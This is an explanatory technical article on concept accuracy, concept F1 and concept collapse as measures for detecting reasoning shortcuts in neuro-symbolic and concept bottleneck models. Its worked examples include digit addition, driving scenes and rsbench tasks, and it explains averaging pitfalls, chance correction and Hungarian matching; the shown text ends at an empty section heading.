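# Concept Collapse, Concept Accuracy and Concept F1: Measuring Whether a Network's Internal Concepts Are Distinct

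## How a network can give right answers from wrong concepts

Many neural networks reach an answer in two stages. The first works out properties of the input that a person could name, such as the colour of a traffic light or the value of a handwritten digit. The second derives the answer from those properties, which researchers call concepts. Researchers like this design because people can inspect the concepts, cite them when explaining a decision, and reuse them in a new task with different rules. These benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. Training on final answers alone does not ensure this, because a network can answer perfectly while merging some concepts and swapping others. Concept accuracy, concept F1 and concept collapse are scores for finding such errors by comparing a network's concepts with human annotations.

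A concept takes one value from a fixed set. A digit has ten possible values, and "red light" has two, present or absent. The ground-truth concept, G, is the value an annotator would assign to the input, and the learned concept, C, is the value the model assigns. The label, Y, is the final answer, such as "stop" or the sum of two digits.

### Three kinds of model

A model's concept extractor turns inputs into concepts, and its inference layer turns those concepts into a label.

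In a neuro-symbolic model, people write the inference layer as logical rules, and training does not change them. Only the extractor is a neural network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified driving task in which the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. DeepProbLog, a much-studied neuro-symbolic system, adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that entail "stop". Here, that is every combination except "no red light and no pedestrian", so the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Logic Tensor Networks, another such system, use degrees of truth from fuzzy logic instead. Training usually adjusts the extractor until the model predicts the right labels. The training data rarely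 include the true concepts, because annotating them is expensive.

A concept bottleneck model has the same two parts but also learns the inference layer, typically a single linear layer whose weights show how much each concept counted towards the answer. Developers normally supply at least a few concept annotations. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) note in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* that without any annotations, such a model would be equivalent to an ordinary network. In one test, they gave it 100 annotated examples covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9.

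An ordinary network has no designated place for concepts. Researchers look for them after training, usually by fitting a small classifier (a probe) to the network's activations, and then score the probe's predictions. A poor score can therefore be due to the network or the probe.

### Two reasoning shortcuts

In the simplest example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and must output their sum. Its inference layer already contains the rule of addition. The training set has two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The extractor handles each image separately. Marconato and colleagues point out that it can satisfy both examples with the correct reading of the digits or with wrong ones, including the two on the right of this table.

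| Digit in the image | Correct reading | Wrong, all distinct | Wrong, two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum for 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Sum for 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the training set. One is right, 35 keep the four digits distinct but give at least one of them the wrong value, and 24 merge two digits into one.

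Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, named such solutions reasoning shortcuts. The model predicts the labels correctly and obeys the rules, but assigns the concepts wrongly. The standard description uses a function α, the concept remapping, which maps each ground-truth concept to the concept the model learns in its place. Each column of readings in the table is one such function. The intended α is the identity. If β stands for the rules, a reasoning shortcut is any other α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of concepts g in the training data.

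In this case, adding two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, solves the problem. The image of a 5 can then only mean 5, which fixes the meanings of 4 and 3 through the sums they share with 5, and then the meaning of 2.

The problem is harder to fix in the driving task. A red light and a pedestrian both mean "stop", so a model that mistakes each for the other still makes the right decision every time. In the calculation above, swapping the two probabilities (0.2 for the red light, 0.9 for the pedestrian) again gives 0.92. A training set with every possible combination of lights and pedestrians would not help, since the rule treats the two alike. Leaving green lights aside, three combinations require a stop: a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both. An extractor that processes the scene as a whole can read each of these as any of the three, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets of readings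 that always give the right label, and 26 of them are wrong.

When the model also learns the inference layer, it can learn a wrong rule along with wrong concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and it trains on every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. It can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training pairs, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

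### Why label accuracy does not expose the error

A model with a reasoning shortcut produces the same labels as a correct model, so the two have the same label accuracy and training loss, and the loss does not favor either one. This proves only that shortcuts are possible. A network might still tend to learn the intended concepts on its own.

Experiments suggest that complete training data often does not prevent shortcuts, in which a network gives right answers from wrong concepts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three neuro-symbolic systems on digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training data, and collected 30 near-optimal models of each. When the extractor processed both images jointly, between 83% and 100% of the models had acquired a shortcut. When it had to process each digit separately, none had, so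 a suitable architecture was enough to prevent shortcuts on this task.

Repeated training runs show how little the labels constrain the concepts. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a playing-card task in which a card's value is its rank times a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of spades (2 × 3) are both worth 6. Over five runs, label accuracy converged to the same value, but final concept accuracy varied widely. Each run swapped different cards of equal value and merged a different number of them. Such disagreement between runs is one of the few warning signs of wrong concepts that require no concept annotations.

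A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its concepts are right. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained three systems on sums of the digits 0 to 4, choosing the pairs so that only the 0 had a single possible reading. Label accuracy was at least 90%, while concept accuracy was about 43%. Confidence in the concepts was nonetheless high. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was about 70 percentage points for concepts and no more than 2 for labels. On sums left out of training, concept accuracy hardly changed, at about 40%, but the wrong concepts now produced wrong labels, and label accuracy fell almost to zero.

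### What goes wrong when the concepts are reused

A reasoning shortcut does no harm if the network only needs to label familiar data correctly, but it can cause harm when the concepts are reused for another task. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that reuses the concept extractor from the driving task, with one added rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. If the extractor reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when people are in the road.

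The consequences depend on how the extractor confuses pedestrians with red lights. If it reports both as red lights, the ambulance could run people over. If it reports both as pedestrians, the ambulance waits at every red light, which defeats its purpose but runs nobody over. If it swaps the two, both problems occur. All three extractors look equally good on the original task.

Wrong concepts also make a network's explanations unreliable. When a car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation may refer to a red light that is not there. Wrong concepts weaken formal verification too, because a proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active guarantees little if that concept responds to something else.

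Bortolotti and colleagues ran the ambulance scenario on synthetic traffic scenes and scored the predicted actions with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. DeepProbLog fell from 0.80 under the original rules to 0.62 under the new ones, and Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary network had the best score under the original rules but fell from 0.93 to 0.47. Its drop is harder to interpret because an ordinary network has no separate set of rules to replace, so some of the drop probably reflects the old rules built into its weights rather than the quality of its concepts.

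### The concept confusion matrix

Anyone with concept annotations can inspect the errors directly, usually with a concept confusion matrix, M. It has a row for each ground-truth value and a column for each learned value. Each cell holds the share of inputs with the row's true value that the model assigned to the column's value, so every row with test examples sums to 1.

In this example, a driving model sees exactly one of three things in each image, a red light, a pedestrian or a green light, and the test set has equal numbers of each. The three matrices below belong to three versions of the model, all with perfect label accuracy.

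Correct:

| | C: red light | C: pedestrian | C: green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: red light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G: pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G: green light | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapped:

| | C: red light | C: pedestrian | C: green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: red light | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G: pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G: green light | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merged:

| | C: red light | C: pedestrian | C: green light |
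|---|---|---|---|
| G: red light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G: pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G: green light | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Concepts are correct when all the weight lies on the diagonal, and distinct when no two rows put weight in the same column. Correct concepts are always distinct, but distinct concepts can be incorrect, as the swapped matrix shows. A single score can't measure both properties. The swapped model gets only a third of the images right, compared with two thirds for the merged model, but it has lost no information, so exchanging the two names would correct it. Renaming can't fix the merged model, because its concepts no longer record which of the two things was in the image.

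A swap is an error in a neuro-symbolic model, because the rules refer to concepts by name and a new rule about red lights will act on the wrong objects. If a model learns its own inference layer, the names may be arbitrary to begin with, so a swap need not be an error. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept learned concepts that match the true ones after reordering or one-to-one renaming, provided that the inference layer undoes the change.

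Matrices from real models are larger, and most of their cells hold fractions. A matrix for digits has ten rows, and when a task has several yes-or-no concepts, each row may stand for a combination of them.

### The benchmark tasks and the origin of the measures

Four tasks supply most of the results on these scores. In all of them a model can predict the labels from wrong concepts.

- MNAdd-EvenOdd, also written MNIST-EvenOdd, asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. Training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones, which leaves room for shortcuts even when the extractor processes each digit separately.
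- Kand-Logic shows two or three images, each containing three geometric figures. The concepts are the shape and colour of every figure, and the label says whether the images fit a logical pattern, for example that each contains figures of three different colours.
- BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam images, about 16,000 of them for training. From 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "green light" or "obstacle", the model must work out which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right.
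- SDD-OIA is a synthetic counterpart with the same concepts and actions in computer-generated 3D scenes. Researchers can control what appears in each scene and change the rules, as in the ambulance test.

Accuracy, F1 and confusion matrices are standard tools for judging any classifier. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues applied them to reasoning shortcuts in the paper with the ambulance example, reporting F1 for both concepts and labels and publishing concept confusion matrices for BDD-OIA. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues introduced concept collapse, which measures only the merging of concepts. It was part of rsbench, a suite that combines the metrics with ready-made tasks and data generators. Later work has adopted these metrics. For example, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses concept accuracy, concept F1 and collapse to test whether labelling a single image for each concept value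 prevents shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic.

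## Concept accuracy and concept F1

Concept accuracy and concept F1 require a test set that gives the true concepts of every input. PyC Team's textbook chapter *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability* lists three basic measurements for concept-based models: how learned concepts compare with true ones, the effect of changing a concept by hand, and whether the concepts suffice to predict the label.

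Each name covers several formulas, and on the same predictions one formula can give 0.95 and another 0.

### Averaging accuracy over concepts

For a test set of N inputs with k concepts each, let g(j) be the true value of concept j in an input and c(j) the value the model assigns. There are three common forms of accuracy:

- Per-concept accuracy: A(j) = (number of inputs with c(j) = g(j)) / N
- Mean concept accuracy: (A(1) + A(2) + … + A(k)) / k
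- All-concepts-correct accuracy: (number of inputs with c(j) = g(j) for every j) / N

Mean concept accuracy can be much higher than the share of images in which a model gets every concept right. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on each of the 21 concepts in the driving tasks, and its errors are independent across concepts. Its mean concept accuracy is 95%, but it gets all 21 concepts right in only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% of images. To get all 21 right in 95% of images, it would need about 99.8% accuracy on each concept.

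Real errors are rarely independent. With 21 concepts and a 5% error rate, a model makes slightly more than one error per image on average. It can still get every concept right in 95% of images if the errors all fall in the same dark or blurred ones, but every image can contain an error if they are spread as widely as possible. A mean concept accuracy of 95% is therefore compatible with any all-correct accuracy from 0 to 95%. All-correct accuracy matters more when rules combine many concepts, though a single unreliable concept can lower it, and it doesn't identify which one.

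Accuracy also depends on how researchers code a concept. A digit can be one concept with ten values or ten yes-or-no concepts ("is it a 0?", "is it a 1?" and so on). *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses the second coding, so a pair of digits becomes 20 yes-or-no concepts. Under this coding, a model that mistakes a 3 for an 8 is wrong about "3" and "8" but right about the other eight digits. A model that misreads every digit would have 80% mean concept accuracy, and one that answered "no" to all ten questions would have 90%. With one ten-valued concept, both would score 0. Song and Hoehndorf use F1 as their main concept score.

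### F1 and rare concepts

F1 leaves out the cases in which a model correctly reports that something is absent. For a yes-or-no concept, let TP be the number of true positives (present and predicted), FP the false positives (absent but predicted) and FN the false negatives (present but missed). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's detections that are right. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual occurrences that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to the formula in the documentation of scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used Python library:

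F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 can be computed for any value of a concept, not only "present". For "absent", or for each of the ten values of a digit, the calculation treats that value as the positive class and all others as negative. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over the values of one concept. Mean F1 over many yes-or-no concepts instead averages one F1 score from each concept.

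Suppose a concept is present in 5 of 100 test images. One model never predicts it. Another correctly predicts it in four of those five images but also wrongly predicts it in six others.

| Score | Never predicts the concept | Finds 4 of 5, with 6 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1 for "present" | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "absent" | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Macro F1 over both values | 0.49 | 0.75 |
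| F1 weighted by frequency | 0.93 | 0.94 |

For the first model, TP and FP are 0 and FN is 5, so F1 for "present" is 0. For "absent", TP is 95, FP is 5 and FN is 0, so F1 is 190 / 195 ≈ 0.97. The macro average is about 0.49. The weighted average multiplies each F1 by the share of images with that value, 0.05 and 0.95, which restores most of the imbalance that F1 was meant to remove.

Accuracy ranks the two models in the wrong order for most purposes. A driving system could use the second model's detections, whereas the first model has no detector.

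The phrase "macro F1" is ambiguous when a task has many yes-or-no concepts. It can mean the average over concepts of F1 for "present", or an average that also includes F1 for "absent". In *rsbench*, concept F1 for the driving tasks is a mean over 21 concepts. If all 21 were as rare as the one above, a model that always answered "absent" would score 0 if the mean used each concept's F1 for "present", 0.49 if it used the unweighted average of each concept's F1 for "present" and "absent", and 0.93 if it used each concept's weighted F1. A reported score of 0.5 could therefore come from a moderately good extractor under the first definition, or from one that ignores the image under the second.

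These floors vary with the data. A model that always predicts the more common value of a yes-or-no concept has a macro F1 of q / (1 + q), where q is that value's share of the data. This lies between a third and a half. With ten equally frequent digits, always predicting the same digit gives a macro F1 of only 0.02. F1 for "present" can be misleadingly high when a concept is common. If a concept is present in 80 of 100 images, a model that always answers "present" gets 0.89.

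### F1 when a concept has several values

MNAdd-Half, a small task from rsbench, shows how reasoning shortcuts affect concept F1 and accuracy. It uses only the digits 0 to 4, and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. In the other two, if the model reads a 2 as the number a, it must read a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. Since no reading may exceed 4, a can be 2, 3 or 4. The solution with a = 2 is correct, and the other two are shortcuts.

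| Digit in the image | Correct | Shortcut with a = 3 | Shortcut with a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy, all digits equally frequent | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Macro F1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Each shortcut gets two of the five digits right and merges two digits into one, but their F1 scores differ because F1 depends on which digit the model reads the merged ones as. In the last column, the model reads every 3 as a 1. Half of its 1s are then wrong, and F1 for the digit 1 falls from 1 to 0.67. In the column before it, the model reads both 2 and 4 as 3. It never reads a real 3 correctly, so F1 for that digit is 0 with or without the merger. Concept F1 therefore falls for some mergers but not others, which is a reason to measure concept collapse separately.

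In the same task, accuracy depends on the mix of test inputs. If each of the four training sums appears equally often in the test set, three of every eight digits are 0s, and both shortcuts have an accuracy of 0.50 instead of 0.40. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each digit, is 0.40 on either test set. It is also the average of the diagonal of the concept confusion matrix, since each row sums to 1.

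### Averaging rules and software defaults

A third kind of average, micro F1, adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives, then applies the formula once. For a concept with exactly one true and one predicted value per input, micro F1 equals accuracy. Every wrong prediction counts as one false positive for the predicted value and one false negative for the true value, so the formula reduces to correct predictions divided by all predictions.

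With many yes-or-no concepts, micro F1 differs from accuracy but mostly reflects performance on the common concepts. Suppose a model is perfect on a concept present in 80 of 100 images and never predicts another that is present in 5. Micro F1 is 160 / 165 ≈ 0.97, but the two concepts' F1 scores for "present" are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.50.

Researchers who call a library function without choosing an average get the function's default. Scikit-learn defaults to binary F1, which scores one positive class. In TorchMetrics, another popular library, the multiclass function defaults to the macro average (*F-1 Score*), but the general F1 function in an older version defaulted to the micro average, so anyone who used that default to compute concept F1 for digits was reporting accuracy.

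F1 is undefined for a concept that never occurs in the test set and that the model never predicts, because the formula becomes 0 / 0. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 in this case. If one of 21 concepts is missing from the test set, a flawless model would then have a mean F1 of 20 / 21 ≈ 0.95. Leaving the missing concept out of the mean avoids lowering the score, but the mean then covers only 20 concepts.

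The order in which one averages and computes F1 can matter more than any of this. Suppose one concept has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the average F1 is also 0.18. Averaging precision and recall across the two concepts first gives 0.55 for both, and therefore an F1 of 0.55.

### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 60% is good for a ten-valued digit and poor for a yes-or-no concept that is absent 95% of the time. Chance-corrected accuracy puts such figures on a common scale:

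Corrected accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A score of 1 means every prediction is right, and 0 means the model does no better than the baseline. Choosing the baseline is difficult. The table below shows the two models' scores on the rare concept under three different baselines.

| Baseline | Never predicts the concept | Finds 4 of 5, with 6 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.90 | 0.86 |
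| Always the most common value | 0 | −0.40 |
| Random guesses at the model's own rates | 0 | 0.50 |

The coin-toss baseline corrects almost nothing here because it doesn't account for how rare the concept is. The second baseline is right 95% of the time, and the second model scores below it because it makes seven errors, while always answering "absent" would make five. The third baseline gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement. The second model predicts "present" for 10% of images, so random guesses at that rate would be right with probability 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50. Kappa is useful for checking whether a model's predictions track a concept at all. Users who want as few errors as possible, and mind false alarms as much as misses, should compare the model with the most common value.

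Researchers can also remove the imbalance from the test set. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of simulated traffic images that differ in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way an object faces. When every scene appears once in each state of a two-state concept, always giving the same answer yields 50% accuracy, and the background doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

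However, an F1 score from a balanced test set does not apply to ordinary data, where the concept is rarer. The second model above finds 80% of occurrences and raises a false alarm in about 6% of the other images. If half of the test images contained the concept, these rates would give an F1 of 0.86 instead of 0.53. F1 is lower when the concept is rare because false alarms make up a much larger share of the model's detections.

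A score far below the baseline is also informative. If a model always predicts the opposite of the correct label for a yes-or-no concept that is present in half of the images, its accuracy is 0 and its kappa is −1, but its predictions still contain all the information about the concept.

### Matching concepts that have no names

Bortolotti and colleagues describe concepts as anonymous when a model learns both them and its inference layer without annotations, meaning that users have to work out afterwards which concept is which. Until they do, accuracy and F1 have no meaning, because there is no c(j) to compare with g(j).

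The usual solution is to pair the learned concepts with the true ones by Hungarian matching, a method from 1955 for finding the best one-to-one assignment. With correlations as the measure of fit, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on annotated inputs and record every learned concept next to every true one.
2. Compute the correlation between each learned concept and each true concept, and arrange the results in a table.
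3. Drop the minus signs, since a concept that is always inverted carries as much information as one that is always right.
4. Find the one-to-one assignment with the largest total correlation.
5. Rename the learned concepts accordingly, and exchange "present" and "absent" wherever the original correlation was negative.
6. Compute accuracy and F1 as usual.

Suppose a model has three anonymous concepts with these correlations:

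| | Red light | Pedestrian | Green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learned concept | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Second learned concept | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Third learned concept | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

Pairing the first concept with its best match, the red light, would leave the pedestrian for the second and give a total of 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.70. Hungarian matching instead pairs the first with the pedestrian and the second with the red light, for a total of 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.90 = 2.10. The third concept becomes "green light" after inversion. One could check all six assignments of three concepts by hand, but 21 concepts have about 5 × 10¹⁹ assignments, and the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

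The result also shows a weakness of the method. The first learned concept is now named "pedestrian", although it correlates more strongly with red lights. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that matching recovers the true correspondence exactly if each learned concept equals a single true concept up to an invertible transformation. If the model has mixed its concepts, the correspondence can be arbitrarily hard to recover, but the algorithm still assigns a complete set of names.

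Matching removes naming errors, namely swapped concepts and inverted answers. For concepts with several values, researchers can match the values in the same way, using the confusion matrix instead of correlations. Ordinary correlation works poorly there because it treats digits as quantities, so a consistent but jumbled renaming of the digits can have a correlation near zero. In the earlier example with three traffic concepts, matching the values raises the swapped model's accuracy from one third to 1 and leaves the merged model's at two thirds.

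However, if a neuro-symbolic model with fixed rules swapped the concepts of pedestrians and red lights, matching would give it a perfect score and hide the reasoning shortcut.

Matching also inflates the scores of models that have learned nothing. For example, if a yes-or-no concept is present in half of ten test images, a model that guesses at random has an expected accuracy of 50%. If researchers may invert its answers whenever that raises the score, the expected accuracy rises to about 62%. With a thousand images the gain shrinks to about one percentage point, but it grows with the number of concepts available for matching. Choosing the assignment on one set of images and computing the scores on another avoids this inflation.

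### Which output to score

A neuro-symbolic model can produce two sets of concepts for the same input. The raw output comes straight from the extractor. The decoded output is the most probable combination of concepts that is consistent with the rules and a given label.

In the driving task, suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.4 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the raw output is that neither is present. But the probability of "stop" is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58, so the model predicts "stop", and the rules then require at least one of the two concepts to be present. The decoded output is a red light alone, because its probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 is higher than the 0.18 for a pedestrian alone and the 0.12 for both.

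If the image shows only a red light, decoding raises the number of correct concepts from one to two. If it shows only a pedestrian, decoding lowers the number from one to zero, because it adds a false red light and still misses the pedestrian. Decoding guarantees that the concepts are consistent with the label, but under a reasoning shortcut, wrong concepts are also consistent with it.

Song and Hoehndorf score the raw output in all their main tables, so that the extractor gets no credit for concepts that only the symbolic step recovers. In a separate test across training runs, they also report F1 for the output decoded with the model's own predicted label. Decoding with the true label would be a much easier test. An extractor that recognises only the first of two digits would then get both right every time, since the second digit is the sum minus the first. Such scores would be a poor measure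 of what the extractor can recognise, and nobody could reproduce them in use, when the true label is unknown.

Some models do not output concepts directly. To include a method called SPL in their comparison, Song and Hoehndorf had to add a component that outputs concepts, so the score partly reflects that component. For ensembles such as BEARS, an evaluator has to choose whether to score the average of all members or a single member. For vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, an evaluator can score the answers or a probe on the activations. Theodoridis and colleagues found cases where a probe could detect a concept but the model still answered wrongly.

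A confusion matrix also depends on whether it is built from the extractor's most probable concepts or from its average probabilities. Bortolotti and colleagues use averages in their theory. For each true concept, their concept remapping α gives the mean of the probabilities that the extractor assigns across all inputs showing that concept. An extractor that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 on every image has an accuracy of 100% if one takes the most probable digit, but the diagonal cells of the averaged matrix are only 0.6. The two matrices can look quite different for an uncertain model and identical for one that is always certain.

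### What a paper needs to state

Two concept scores are comparable only if readers can establish that they measure the same thing. For that, a paper needs to give:

- The concepts in the average and how it codes them. Song and Hoehndorf, for example, use a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a single choice between stopping and moving forward. An F1 from this version says little about performance on the full task.
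- The test data. MNAdd-EvenOdd comes with 960 test examples that resemble the training data and 5,040 with new sums. If a paper pools them, the new sums make up 84% of the result.
- The kind of accuracy or F1, including the order of averaging and the treatment of concepts that never occur in the test set.
- How often each concept value occurs, or the score of a constant predictor on the same data.
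- Any matching of names, with the measure of fit and the data used to choose the assignment.
- The output it scores, the threshold, and whether decoding used the predicted or the true label.
- The number of training runs and the spread between them. Song and Hoehndorf report means and standard deviations over ten runs. In the playing-card task, a single run could have given almost any impression of the method's concept accuracy.

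## Concept collapse: definition, calculation and blind spots

Accuracy and F1 both count errors, but neither shows whether a model has merged two concepts or swapped them. F1 also penalises some mergers more than others, which is why the two shortcuts in MNAdd-Half have different macro F1 scores. Concept collapse (Cls) is based on how many different values the model uses, whether or not they are correct. Both shortcuts have a Cls of 0.2. Concept collapse is unrelated to the similarly named neural collapse, a geometric pattern in the last layer of trained classifiers.

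### The formula

Cls = 1 − p / m

Here m is the number of different values that occur in the test set as true values or predictions, and p is the number of values the model predicts at least once. In the concept confusion matrix M, which has a row and a column for each of the m values, p is the number of columns with a nonzero entry.

In MNAdd-Half, a correct model predicts all five digits, so p and m are both 5 and Cls is 0. The shortcut that reads the digits 0 to 4 as 0, 1, 3, 2 and 3 never predicts a 4. That leaves four non-empty columns out of five, so Cls = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The shortcut that reads them as 0, 1, 4, 1 and 2 never predicts a 3 and gets the same score.

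Because m counts only values that occur, a flawless model has a collapse of 0 on any test set. The extractor for this task has ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, but the images show only five digits. If m were 10, even the correct model would have a collapse of 0.5.

Models can lose many more values and still predict every training label correctly:

- *rsbench* gives an example of a shortcut for MNAdd-EvenOdd that reads the digits 0 to 9 as 5, 5, 7, 7, 9, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. It uses five values out of ten, so Cls is 0.5, and it gets no digit right.
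- In confusion matrices that Marconato and colleagues published in 2023, before the score existed, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had learned shortcuts for the same task that used only three digits. Three columns out of ten correspond to a collapse of 0.7.
- When the label is only whether a sum is odd, a model can replace every digit by 0 or 1, as Bortolotti and colleagues point out. Eight of the ten values then disappear, and Cls is 0.8.

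At least one column always has a nonzero entry, so Cls cannot exceed 1 − 1/m. This maximum is 0.5 for a yes-or-no concept and 0.9 for ten digits. A score of 0.5 means that the model always gives the same answer if the concept is yes-or-no, but that it still uses five of the values if the concept is a digit. Dividing Cls by 1 − 1/m makes the maximum 1 in every task.

### From predictions to a score

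Most tasks have several concepts per image. The procedure in *rsbench* treats each combination of concept values, or concept vector, as one value:

1. For each test image, take the concept vector that the extractor considers most likely.
2. Convert every true and every predicted vector to an integer, for example by reading its yes-or-no values as a binary number.
3. Form the union of the true and predicted integers. Its size is m.
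4. Count the different predicted integers to get p, and apply the formula.

Suppose a driving model has two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", but reports both red lights and pedestrians as red lights. In the table, the first entry in each vector is for "red light" and the second is for "pedestrian", with 1 meaning "present".

| True vector | Integer | Predicted probabilities | Most likely vector | Integer |
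|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 and 0.2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.9 and 0.3 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.9 and 0.4 | (1, 0) | 2 |

The union is {0, 1, 2, 3}, so m is 4. The model predicts only 0 and 2, so p is 2 and Cls is 0.5. It still makes the right decision about stopping in all four cases.

Collapse (Cls) must be calculated from definite predictions, so the procedure first takes the most likely vector. Neural networks usually give every value at least a small probability, so every column in a matrix of average probabilities would contain some weight, and Cls would be 0 for every model.

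### Whole vectors or one concept at a time

One can also compute Cls separately for each concept. In the example above, the model sometimes predicts a red light and sometimes does not, so "red light" has a collapse of 0. It never predicts a pedestrian, so "pedestrian" has a collapse of 0.5. The average is 0.25, half the score for whole vectors. Separate scores show which concept has disappeared.

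Separate scores can miss a merger that involves a combination of concepts. For example, a model might label every scene correctly, except that it labels a red light with a pedestrian as a red light alone. It predicts each concept as present in some images and absent in others, so each has a collapse of 0. But it never predicts the vector (1, 1), so Cls for whole vectors is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. This error is dangerous because an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency would not stop for a pedestrian crossing at one.

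Separate scores are also coarse for yes-or-no concepts. If both answers occur in the test set, Cls can only be 0 or 0.5, and predicting each answer once is enough to score 0. A detector that finds one pedestrian in a thousand therefore gets the same score as one that finds them all.

### What a positive score proves

By the pigeonhole principle, a model that predicts fewer different values than occur in the test set must have merged some of them. Let t be the number of different true values in the test set and p the number of different values the model predicts. Each true value has a most frequent prediction, so if p is smaller than t, at least two true values must have the same one.

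A positive Cls shows only that the model never predicts at least one true value, since m − p is the number of such values. It does not guarantee that p is smaller than t, because m also includes predicted values that never occur as true values. A true value can be missing from the predictions because the model has merged it with another, or because the model has given it a name from outside the test set. Suppose a test set contains only 0s and 1s, and a model reads every 0 as a 2 and every 1 as a 3. Then m counts all four values and p counts the two predicted ones, so Cls is 0.5 although the model has merged nothing.

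Reasoning shortcuts can cause this false alarm. In the addition example with images of 2, 3, 4 and 5, one shortcut maps the four digits to 4, 1, 3 and 6. It keeps them distinct, but the true and predicted digits together include six values, so Cls is 1 − 4/6 ≈ 0.33. Another shortcut maps them to 4, 1, 5 and 4, which merges the 2 and the 5. The model now predicts three of five values, so Cls is 0.4. The two scores are close, although only the second model has lost information.

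Comparing p with t separates the two cases, because the first shortcut predicts four values for four true digits and the second predicts only three. A paper that reports Cls should therefore also give p and t. When the model learns its own inference layer and the names of its values are arbitrary, it makes sense to match predicted values with true ones before computing Cls. If the score is still positive after as many predicted values as possible have been given the name of a true value, a merger is the cause.

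In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues count the need for concept annotations as a major downside of accuracy, F1 and collapse. Collapse depends on annotations less than the other two do, because an evaluator can count the different values a model predicts without annotating any images. An evaluator who knows that all ten digits occur in the test set can tell that a model predicting only three has merged some of them, without knowing which image shows which digit.

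### Swaps and stray predictions

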